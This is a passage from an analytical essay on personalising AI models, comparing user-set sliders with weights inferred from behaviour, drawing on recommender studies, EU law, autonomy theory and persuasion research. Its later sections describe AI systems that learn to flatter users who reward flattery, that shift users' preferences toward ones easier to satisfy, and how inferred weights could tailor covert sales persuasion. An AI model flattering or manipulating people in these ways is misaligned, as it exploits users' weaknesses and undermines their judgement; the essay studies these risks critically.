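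If the default suits 60% of users and a quarter of the others change it to a setting that suits them, 70% end up with a suitable setting. A developer could reach the same share without a control by finding a default that suits 70%. Low use of controls would therefore favour a better default or inferred weights, which adapt without any action from the user. Most field evidence on how many people use controls comes from recommender systems.

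### Choosing how to get film recommendations

MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, began letting users choose their recommendation algorithm in late 2014. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) followed 3,005 existing users for up to five months. They randomly assigned each user one of three algorithms to start with. Two were personalised, and the site's menu described the third as non-personalised. The site showed every user a notice that explained the choice and pointed to the control.

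Of these users, 748 (24.9%) changed the algorithm at least once, and 539 (17.9%) ended with a different one than they started with. The other 82% ended with the algorithm they had been randomly assigned, including 209 who had tried others and switched back. Users who changed the algorithm made a median of three changes, and half of them made their last change within 18 hours of first seeing the new site.

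These users were probably keener than most, since the median account was over four years old and had 354 film ratings. But many of the 3,005 users barely used the new site. Among those with at least a month of data, 83.4% of those who had switched algorithms came back a week or more later, compared with 54.5% of the rest. If a quarter of this group had switched, about a third of those who came back had switched algorithms.

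A second MovieLens experiment let people adjust how popular or obscure their recommended films were. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, a summary by GroupLens, the research group behind the site, reports that users found their adjusted lists more helpful and closer to their preferences than the originals. Most wanted more popular films, while a minority wanted more obscure ones. When most people move a control in the same direction, the default is probably wrong for many who never touch the control, and the developer can help them by moving the default that way.

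Recent field data is more limited. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports 248 settings changes and at least 79 uses of a "don't recommend" option in a 53-day trial of a recommender with user controls. It is hard to tell from such totals how many people made changes. In the MovieLens data, for example, a single user made 7,296 of the 11,423 changes.

Experiments with paid participants can't show how often people use preference controls on their own, because researchers draw attention to the controls. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants learned from the instructions that they could move an "interest" slider to change the number of articles on a topic. Even with a $15 payment for completing the study, 44 of the 146 participants failed a check on whether they were reading the articles, and ordinary users have less reason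 to pay attention to a slider.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube's buttons let people reject a recommendation after they have seen it. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, September 2022) tested them with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. Clicking it triggered one of YouTube's own buttons, assigned at random to each volunteer. Research assistants and a machine-learning model then assessed whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

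In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) asked American adults about the same buttons and adjusted the 274 usable responses to match YouTube's adult users in age and gender. The table combines the two studies. The usage figures cover only people who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations.

| Button | Knew about it | Had used it | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
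|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 43% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 29% |
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 12% |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 11% |

Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, which did little, but only about a third knew about the button that worked best in Mozilla's test. People who knew about the two buttons made for rejecting recommendations had usually tried them, so others seem to leave them unused more because they don't know about them than because they aren't interested. Liu and colleagues report that Mozilla's volunteers were also more than twice as likely to reject a video when the button appeared prominently on it than when they had to open a menu or leave the page.

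The two studies got different results for "Not interested". Liu and colleagues created simulated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeatedly pressed the button on recommendations from channels on that topic. This removed 88% of them from the homepage, on average, but had no significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's figure was 11%. Part of the difference is probably that the simulated accounts stopped watching the topic after pressing the button, while real people may have gone on watching similar videos, which the system would treat as a sign of interest. The studies also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one and Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels.

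YouTube objected to Mozilla's audit. According to 9to5Google, a spokesperson said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That may be a reasonable policy, but users can't tell from the label "Not interested" whether it applies to one video, one channel or a whole subject. A slider called "caution" could mislead people about its scope in the same way.

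### What ChatGPT lets users set

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's characteristics in December 2025. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) lists four of them: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. For each, users can choose more, less or default. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a choice affects the current chat and new ones, and works alongside the user's selected personality, custom instructions and saved memories.

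Each of these settings has three positions rather than a continuous range, and OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style. It does not mention reward scores or weights, so the settings should not be treated as stated weights in Wang and colleagues' sense. The model might receive the setting as a sentence in its instructions, or OpenAI might have trained it to respond to the setting in some other way. The help page also gives no figures on how many people use the feature.

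OpenAI mentions brevity in its introduction to the feature, but none of the four characteristics controls length. In the PRISM data, length is the text feature most strongly associated with ratings. ChatGPT users who want shorter answers can ask for them in custom instructions, but they have to know to do so.

The default also matters to people who change these settings, because "more" and "less" are relative to it. If a new model is cooler by default, someone who chose "less warm" for the old one may get colder replies than they wanted. This could easily happen, as the default has already changed enough for people to complain. Engadget suggests that OpenAI added the settings because of the outcry when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and seemed less friendly, and reports that some users also complained about the tone of GPT-5.2.

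An inferred profile that users can edit might get more use than an empty settings page. Some recommenders already have editable profiles. Ekstrand and colleagues noted in 2015 that Amazon let customers view and correct information that fed into their recommendations, and the Meta recommender described earlier also accepts edits. But people have to notice the profile before they can correct it, so it could have the same problem as YouTube's buttons.

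### Checking that a setting works

People may like having a control even when it does little for them. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes an experiment in which 19 users of Letterboxd, a film website, spent eight minutes looking for recommendations with a tool that let them type what they wanted, and eight minutes without it. They agreed that the tool was valuable, but they marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with it and 14% without it, not a significant difference. The tool did clearly reduce the share of films they had already seen, from 15% to 5%.

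A control could work as a placebo, making people more satisfied without changing the output. The MovieLens popularity experiment can't rule out an effect of this kind, because users compared a list they had adjusted with one they hadn't. They may have preferred the adjusted list partly because they had worked on it. To test for a placebo effect, researchers would need to give some participants a control that does nothing and compare their satisfaction with that of people who have a working control or no control.

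Seeing what a control does would protect users against this. *PILOT* (2025), which studied controls for social media feeds, concludes that people's understanding depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could foresee a control's effect and then notice it in the feed. That is harder with an assistant, because users see one answer at a time and its wording varies between attempts, even under the same settings.

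A user can still test whether the warmth setting makes a noticeable difference. They give the assistant eight ordinary prompts, each in two new chats, once with warmth set to "more" and once with it set to "less", and leave every other setting alone. A friend removes the labels and shuffles each pair, and the user guesses which answer had the warmer setting. Someone who can't tell the difference would get at least seven of the eight right only 3.5% of the time. For emojis and headings, the user can just count them.

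A user can also check the same answers for side effects. OpenAI says answers with "less" warmth will be just as long and complete, so the user can compare word counts and look for missing advice. If the cooler answers are consistently shorter, the setting changes more than warmth.

### What European law requires

A control is also of little use if the system forgets the user's choice. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and, if they offer several options, to let users select and change their preferred one at any time. Article 38 also requires very large platforms, such as Facebook and Instagram, to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

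Meta offered such an option, but Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved to another part of the app (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and make the option directly and easily accessible. The judges reasoned that people choose the non-profiled feed deliberately and don't mean to undo that choice just by moving between sections. They also found that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

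Meta appealed, but on 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). The court did not re-examine whether Meta had broken the law, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point and said it would raise them in full proceedings. Meta told the court that it had made the changes on 6 January, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March.

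The order was still in force in the summer of 2026, but Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly. At the end of July, Fabbri described the court's ruling as still pending. A decision for Meta could bring back the old feed. Bits of Freedom wrote in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (26 August 2026) that it had spent recent months using Meta's platforms to check whether the company was following the court's orders.

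The legal standard for an accessible control is fairly modest. Bits of Freedom argued that a small downward arrow beside "For You" didn't show Instagram users clearly enough that they could switch feeds. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because people commonly recognise the symbol as a menu. Even if they do, Mozilla's experience suggests that far more people would switch if the option were in plain view. The order also leaves the profiled feed as the default, so it protects only people who have already made a choice.

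These rules concern recommender systems on online platforms, so the ruling is at most an analogy for an assistant's settings. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's characteristics carry over to new chats, so they would pass the part of the test about keeping a user's choice.

### Contentment or obstacles

Low use of a control can mean that people are content with the default, or that the control is too hard to find or takes too much work. Regulators don't have good data on this either. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would include how often people use the controls for their recommendations.

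The MovieLens results give some support to the idea that people leave controls alone because they are content. Every user had seen a notice about the control, so it wasn't hidden the way YouTube's buttons are. Among users who didn't switch, the algorithm they started on had no detectable effect on whether they kept using the site. Many of them may not have cared enough to compare algorithms, which can be sensible. If finding and adjusting a setting takes two minutes and saves two seconds per answer, the user saves time overall only after 60 answers.

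But the same experiment shows why keeping the default is weak evidence of preferring it. Users got their starting algorithm at random, so the three groups should have had similar tastes. Few of the people who switched algorithms settled on the non-personalised one. Yet the published counts imply that only about 304 of the users who started on it changed to another. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70% of that group kept an algorithm that few people chose when they compared it with others. Users could learn that it was non-personalised only by opening the menu, and the site's logs don't show how many did.

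For YouTube, the evidence points more clearly to obstacles, since 44% of adult US users didn't know about "Not interested", and most of those who knew about it and needed it had used it. The answer may differ again for an assistant, where a user who dislikes a response can ask for another.

A developer could test whether people who have never opened the settings page are content with the default by showing them two unlabelled answers, one written with the default and the other with a changed setting. If most choose the default answer, they are probably content with it. If most choose the other, the developer should change the default. If they split into two groups that each choose consistently, the developer should put the setting where both groups will see it.

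## Which approach better respects autonomy

A user can have a setting within easy reach and still get answers they wouldn't choose on reflection. Suppose a writer asks an assistant for comments on her drafts. Offered a flattering reply and a candid one, she picks the flattering one about three times in four. Yet she sincerely says she wants candid comments, because praise has never improved a draft. She would set a candour slider near the top, but a system that inferred her weights from her picks would favour flattery. Whether the slider or the inferred weights better respect her autonomy depends on what autonomy is, and philosophers disagree about that.

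### Three accounts of autonomy

The simplest account equates autonomy with control, so a user has autonomy if she decides how the assistant behaves and can change her mind later. A slider meets this standard almost by definition, while a hidden vector fails it even when it estimates her preferences correctly. A supporter of inference could reply that she did control the vector, since it was inferred from her own choices between replies. But control over a setting seems to require knowing that you are setting it, and she didn't know that choosing a reply to read would also affect the tone of later ones.

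On the control account, all of a user's decisions count equally. If she drags a slider down to flattery late one night after a rejection letter, she is just as autonomous as when she set it high.

The two decisions differ under the endorsement account. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires, and that these matter to whether someone acts freely. He contrasted an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, with a willing addict, who is content with the same craving. The writer mildly resembles the unwilling addict, and a vector fitted to her picks would keep giving her praise she wishes she didn't want. Another writer with the same picks might be happy to want praise, and the same vector would suit him well.

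Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the 1970s and added that endorsement counts only if it doesn't result from manipulation or deception. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, and asked why it should represent what the whole person wants. The writer may want candour only because she thinks serious writers ought to want it.

In a 1988 book, Dworkin dropped the requirement that people endorse the desires they act on. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and accept them or try to change them. On this third account, the important question is how a year with the assistant affects the writer's ability to work out what she values. If she hears only praise, she gets few chances to learn whether criticism helps.

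*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are partly constructed in use and also come in layers with different time horizons. The writer's pick tonight, her hopes for this draft and her ambition to write well are all her preferences, and it is unclear which should have authority. Slight evidence suggests that an assistant's manner affects the user's. In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, a more sycophantic reply tended to precede a slightly more sycophantic message from the participant, and the effect in the other direction was larger. But this is a change of manner within one conversation, which is much less than a change of values.

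The table applies the three accounts to five ways of running the writer's assistant.

| Design | Control | Endorsement | Forming and revising values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candour slider she can move | Yes | While it matches what she wants on reflection | Only if something prompts her to reconsider |
| A candour slider she locks for a month | Given up for a month | Yes | Harder until the month ends |
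| A hidden vector that favours flattery | No | No | No |
| A hidden vector that favours candour | No | Yes | She hears criticism but can't examine the setting |
| An inferred vector she can see and edit | Yes | If she edits it on reflection | Yes, because it tells her something about herself |

The accounts differ most on the locked slider and the hidden vector that favours candour. If a system inferred that she wanted criticism and supplied it without asking, she would get what she endorses but have no control over it. Locking the slider protects the wish she endorses from her own late-night edits, but takes control away from her. The last row provides the best autonomy-based argument for inference. "You choose praise three times in four" may tell her something she didn't know, and she can decide what to do about it. That benefit comes from showing her the estimate, whether or not the system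 ever acts on it.

### One record, two selves

The endorsement account matters here only if people's behaviour can differ from what they want on reflection without a system being able to tell. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how this happens. It starts with a guest at a party who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

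In the model, a user scrolls through posts or videos, and two selves share the decisions. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else in that time. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But the impulsive self acts faster, and after any item there is a probability p that it moves on to the next one before the reflective self can leave. This gives

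expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform. The table shows some cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Expected items | Net value to the user |
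|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Use rises from five items to six with either more lasting interest, which makes the user better off, or more temptation, which makes the user worse off, but the platform records only the six items. If it keeps adding temptation, engagement keeps rising until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero net value. In this example, that happens at a p of about 0.71.

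Appealing to impulse can sometimes help, however. Suppose more tempting items are also more valuable, so that v rises by 0.8 for every unit of p. The net value then rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Similarly, a little warmth might help the writer take in criticism, even if a lot of warmth would replace the criticism.

The platform in this model is meant to benefit its users and sells no advertising. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in from a well-meaning third party would make the same mistake if it had only the same data. So a company could fail the writer without any bad motive.

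The model is about time spent on a feed, but choices between replies raise the same difficulty. Suppose the writer picks on impulse 80% of the time, and then chooses the flattering reply 90% of the time. When she stops to think, she chooses it only 10% of the time. Overall, she chooses flattery 74% of the time. Someone who thinks about every choice and simply likes praise might also choose it 74% of the time. Observing another ten thousand picks would give a very precise estimate of that rate, but wouldn't distinguish between the two people.

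The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This contested assumption is close to Frankfurt's view, so Watson's question applies to it too. A reflective self can also be too strict, and someone who regrets every evening off may be wrong to regret them all.

### Inferring what people want instead of predicting what they do

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, with Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan, later turned this into a general complaint about machine learning in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). Their example is a "smart" pantry that is supposed to learn its owner's preferences. The owner has a weakness for Doritos, and as a compromise with himself he keeps a few small bags in the house. Because the pantry tracks how fast the bags empty, it learns what he will eat rather than what he prefers, and it gradually replaces the small bags with large ones.

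They call this an inversion problem because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data doesn't directly measure. They define "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. They compare the task to sonar, where inferring the sea floor from echo times requires the physics of sound in water. Inferring what people want from their clicks similarly requires a psychological theory of how wants turn into clicks.

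They suggest some partial remedies. A system can compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. For the writer, tapping on a reply is quick, while working its suggestions into a draft takes thought, so a gap between the two would be a warning. A company can also ask a small sample of people for their considered preferences, learn how these relate to behaviour, and apply the result to similar users. Where the system can't distinguish a real liking from a temptation, it can at least treat the motive as uncertain.

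Adding another attribute would not solve the problem. A system could include candour among its dimensions and still give it a low weight, because it infers the weight from the same impulsive choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's distinction between inversion and balancing several objectives therefore matters for preference vectors.

Surveying people about what they regret is probably the most practical remedy, but it can override individual choices. In one example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes don't much mind. A pantry that followed this rule would withhold large bags from a 50-year-old who has thought about it and wants them, because other people regret eating that much. It is even more important for such a system to show its conclusions than for one that only predicts behaviour.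 Wojtowicz and colleagues, who apply the inversion problem to preference vectors, object that people cannot inspect or contest opaque inferences.

The remedy also relies on asking people what they want, which gives considerable support to the case for sliders. Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose asking a sample of people rather than everyone, and say that methods for working back from each person's behaviour to what they want don't yet exist.

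### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far behaviour and considered preferences diverge on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets each person would have been shown by Twitter's algorithm, which selected tweets by predicting engagement such as replies, retweets and lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

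Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. Time on the site therefore made the algorithm look better than people's own ratings did, at least on politics.

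These are small differences in what people said they wanted. Engagement was a tolerable guide for most content but unreliable for the most provocative content. That fits the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the reliability of engagement depends on the kind of content.

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical timeline from readers' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept each person's top ten out of about twenty. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer.

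So people's considered choices were also flattering in a way. The writer might find the same if the assistant asked her about its replies one at a time. She could sincerely ask for more replies like the nice one each time and still want candour in general. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite an audit of Facebook in which the feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than other kinds of bias.

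The stated-preference timeline was an exploratory analysis with a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell without any increase in one-sidedness. The audit supports deliberate ratings over engagement, but it didn't test sliders, because participants judged individual tweets.

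### How acceptable people find each method

After the experiment, Kirk and colleagues also asked the *PRISM-X* participants to rate six ways to personalise an assistant. Participants scored each method from 0 to 100 on whether it would make the AI more useful, whether it would let them "keep control and preserve my autonomy", and whether they would feel comfortable with it. Averaged over the three questions, the two active methods scored 74.2 and the four passive ones 52.5. The table gives estimates for each method from the study's regressions.

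| Method | Useful | Autonomy | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (active) | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Ratings of answers (active) | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history (passive) | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics (passive) | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics (passive) | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Physical reactions, by camera (passive) | 41 | 34 | 32 |

Participants thought chat history nearly as useful as ratings, but scored it 12 points lower on autonomy. The overall gap of almost 22 points between active and passive methods is a little misleading, because much of it comes from the camera, which few assistants use. Chat history is much closer to what assistants learn from, and its average score is only about 10 points below that of the active methods.

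The survey supports sliders less than it might seem to, since none of the six methods was a slider. A system that learns from ratings still infers the user's weights, yet it scored only 4 points lower on autonomy than written instructions. The inference people disliked drew on things they hadn't meant as feedback.

Acceptability also differs from autonomy. The autonomy question combined "control" and "autonomy", so it mostly measured whether people felt in control. Answers to the three questions were highly correlated (0.80 to 0.85), which suggests many participants were judging each method overall. Participants had also volunteered their preferences to researchers twice, so they may be more comfortable giving ratings than most users.

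More importantly, someone can approve of a method and still not endorse what it does to them. Participants found ratings highly acceptable, but they gave higher ratings to sycophantic responses. The writer could be comfortable with an assistant that learns from her ratings, and would end up with the flattery she says she doesn't want. The experiments on editable weights showed a similar gap between whether people endorsed a profile and whether it was accurate. A survey can't close either gap, because respondents judge a description of the method before they have lived with the result.

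### Two replies in defence of inference

Supporters of inference can argue that sliders require people to make decisions they are ill-equipped to make. The experiments on attribute ranges suggest that the number the writer enters for candour might not produce the level she intends. If she can't predict what a setting will do, choosing it gives her little control over the result.

This is a good objection to unexplained numbers, but a weaker one to asking people at all. Patients also face decisions they only partly understand, and doctors usually explain the options and let them decide. Few people would want their doctor to infer the answer from their past behaviour. Designers can help explain the options by showing a preview at each end of a slider, or by describing a setting in ordinary words, such as "start with what's wrong with the draft".

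The other reply is that users who leave a default in place haven't necessarily consented to it. Most never open a settings page, so someone else's priorities govern their assistant. In the MovieLens experiment, most people kept an algorithm that the site had assigned at random, which hardly counts as choosing for themselves. The default also favours flattery, since the pooled model in *PRISM-X* learned to flatter from everyone's ratings. An inferred vector would at least draw on the user's own behaviour.

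But a user who ignores the settings page hasn't consented to inference either, and she will probably also ignore the notice that the system is learning from her choices. Both defaults make a decision for her. If the system has noticed that she picks praise three times in four, it could tell her and ask whether she wants that to continue. Answering takes a few seconds and doesn't require her to choose a number, and asking does well on all three accounts.

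The writer's stated wish should outrank her quick picks, because those picks are what she is trying to correct. This argument is weaker for traits that nobody feels divided about. If she always picks bullet points over paragraphs and has never thought about it, inferring that preference doesn't reduce her autonomy, as long as she can change it. Most settings are not matters of self-government, though supporters of sliders sometimes write as though they all were.

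### What a list of weights cannot express

A more radical criticism applies to both sliders and inferred vectors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) criticises preferentism, a cluster of views that includes the idea that an assistant is aligned with a person when it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The paper argues that AI alignment should stop treating preferences as basic, and that an assistant should instead meet standards suited to its role. On this view, debating whether weights should be set by users or inferred from their behaviour leaves out much of what matters to the person.

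A preference weight doesn't record the reason behind it. Suppose two writers both set candour to 0.8. One has a submission due on Friday and needs to find the flaws first. The other finds flattery insulting. By Saturday, only the second writer's reason still applies, but their vectors are still identical. A person who knew the reasons would treat them differently without new instructions.

Duties are also hard to represent as preferences. If the writer also teaches and uses the assistant to draft comments on students' essays, she owes the students honesty whether or not she enjoys giving it. A minimum score for honesty would keep a warm comment from making up for a missing criticism, but it would not record that she owes that honesty to the students, who have never seen her settings.

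Values that someone is still forming are even harder to represent. A beginner may not know yet what sort of criticism they want, and an estimate of 0.5 with a wide margin of error would misdescribe them, because it implies that they have a settled preference and the system is unsure what it is. *Constructive Alignment* warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of a person risks misrepresenting their longer-term commitments, and a beginner may not have any yet.

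As a partial answer, defenders of weights can fairly say that a weight can serve a reason without containing it, just as a thermostat can serve a parent who is worried about a baby. Language-model assistants also accept reasons directly. The writer can type "be blunt, because I submit on Friday", and a capable model may work out that the instruction lapses on Saturday. This favours written instructions over both sliders and vectors, at least for priorities that depend on a reason, although the assistant may misinterpret the words.

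Written instructions won't help the beginner, who can't yet give reasons for a preference. An assistant could give both gentle and blunt feedback on the same draft, then ask a week later which was more useful. By then the beginner could answer from experience with both.

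## How inferred weights could be used to manipulate users

A record that the writer picks praise three times out of four would also be useful to anyone selling her something. Suppose the company behind her assistant offers a paid service that sends manuscripts to publishers. Because the system has learned that she responds to praise, the assistant could praise a draft warmly and mention the service straight afterwards, and she would think she had sent the draft out because it was ready.

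Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about why they acted. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh, and coercion takes away their options, so people usually recognise both. Manipulators can lie, but they can also influence desires and emotions without saying anything false. On this definition, recommending the service and explaining its benefits would be persuasion, but using praise to weaken the writer's judgement just before the offer would be manipulation, even if the praise was accurate.

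The definition fits a company that plans such a pitch better than it fits a system that learned the same behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A company can use inferred weights to choose what will sway a person. But even if nobody intends it, a system that maximises satisfaction may steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, and one that learns from ratings may flatter the people who reward flattery.

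### Choosing what will sway a person

A company could use the same method to estimate what persuades each user, by recording whether they bought something instead of which answer they preferred. A vector fitted to the answers someone likes may not show this, because a person who rates short answers highly may still find a long list of facts more convincing. The company would score each sales message on qualities such as urgency and reassurance, then estimate each user's weights. Suppose an offer normally succeeds 5% of the time and a user's weight on reassurance is 0.8. One more unit of reassurance multiplies the odds of a sale by e^0.8, or about 2.2, raising the success rate to 10.5%.

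Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personal information helps persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent when it had no information about the participant. When it received facts such as their age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the participant would agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%.

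In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personalisation. They gave models participants' demographics or initial attitudes and tried three ways of using this information, including a personalised reward model. According to *Tailored to you*, personalisation had a small effect compared with changes to the models' training or rhetorical strategy. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions by up to 27%.

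The larger study is the better guide to political opinions because it compared personalised AI messages with other AI messages, whereas the debate study's main comparison was with human opponents. Knowing that someone is anxious or outgoing may help more with selling them a holiday than with changing their view of a tax. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones and affected how much people were willing to pay.

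A preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), suggests that an AI system may not need to know much about a person to persuade them. Across 18,978 conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than experts, including championship debaters, and raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. The preprint attributes the advantage mainly to how quickly the systems produced large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

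The experiments that tailored messages to individuals used demographics, stated attitudes or psychological profiles, not a preference vector inferred from choices between an assistant's answers. A 2017 advertising study by Matz and colleagues comes closer. They inferred personality traits from the pages people liked on Facebook, and reported up to 50% more purchases when the ads suited those traits. But Facebook's system decided who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The danger of a vector fitted to sales is therefore plausible, but these experiments can't show how large it would be.

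### Making preferences easier to satisfy

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system could influence people even without a commercial motive. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. If an assistant can change those preferences, it can raise satisfaction either by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

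Suppose a user is learning to program and values explanations. In the first month, the user would rate an explanation 6 out of 10 and finished code 4. But if the assistant supplies finished code that month, the user loses interest in learning, and in the second month would rate finished code 9 and an explanation 3. The table shows three ways of adding up the ratings for the two months.

| What the assistant provides | Ratings at the time | Judged by first-month preferences | Judged by second-month preferences |
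|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations both months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Finished code both months | 13 | 8 | 18 |
| Explanations, then finished code | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Finished code, then explanations | 7 | 10 | 12 |

A system that maximises ratings as the user gives them would supply finished code in both months, because 13 is more than 12. It accepts a worse rating in the first month to get a better one in the second. Its preference vector could be accurate throughout, since the user prefers finished code by the second month. Testing whether the vector predicts the user's choices would therefore not reveal the problem.

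Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the first column of ratings. Standard training from human feedback is closer to the last column, because people judge responses after seeing them. In the example, scoring by the last column favours the change even more strongly, by 18 to 12. They acknowledge that these comparisons simplify how real systems work.

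Judging everything by the original preferences favours explanations in this example, but it can also keep people from outgrowing those preferences. If the user had arrived wanting only finished code, the system would have an incentive to discourage a later interest in learning. A slider that the user sets once could have the same effect if the system treated it as permanent.

Looking only one month ahead would also favour explanations here, by 6 to 4, but a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention immediately, but users lose trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

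Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The most cautious allows influence only if every set of preferences the user could come to hold would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no assistant. Suppose having no assistant is worth 5.5 a month to this user under both sets of preferences, or 11 over the two months. Giving explanations in both months would total only 6 under the changed preferences, and the other three plans would total less than 11 under the original ones. The assistant would therefore have to do nothing, which is safe but doesn't help someone learning to program.

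### Flattering the people who reward it

People reward agreement, though less consistently than the writer does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (a collection of crowdworkers' choices), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

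Some of this agreement was justified, because the user was right. The cases where the user needed correction are more worrying. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how researchers collect preferences. Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's participants may think more about values.

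A weak average preference can hide a few people who strongly prefer flattery. Suppose 10% of users choose a flattering answer over a candid one 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 45% of the time. Overall, people choose flattery 49.5% of the time, so a pooled model would learn a slight preference for candour. A model with an accurate vector for each user would flatter the 10%, which would count as an improvement by the usual measure of personalisation.

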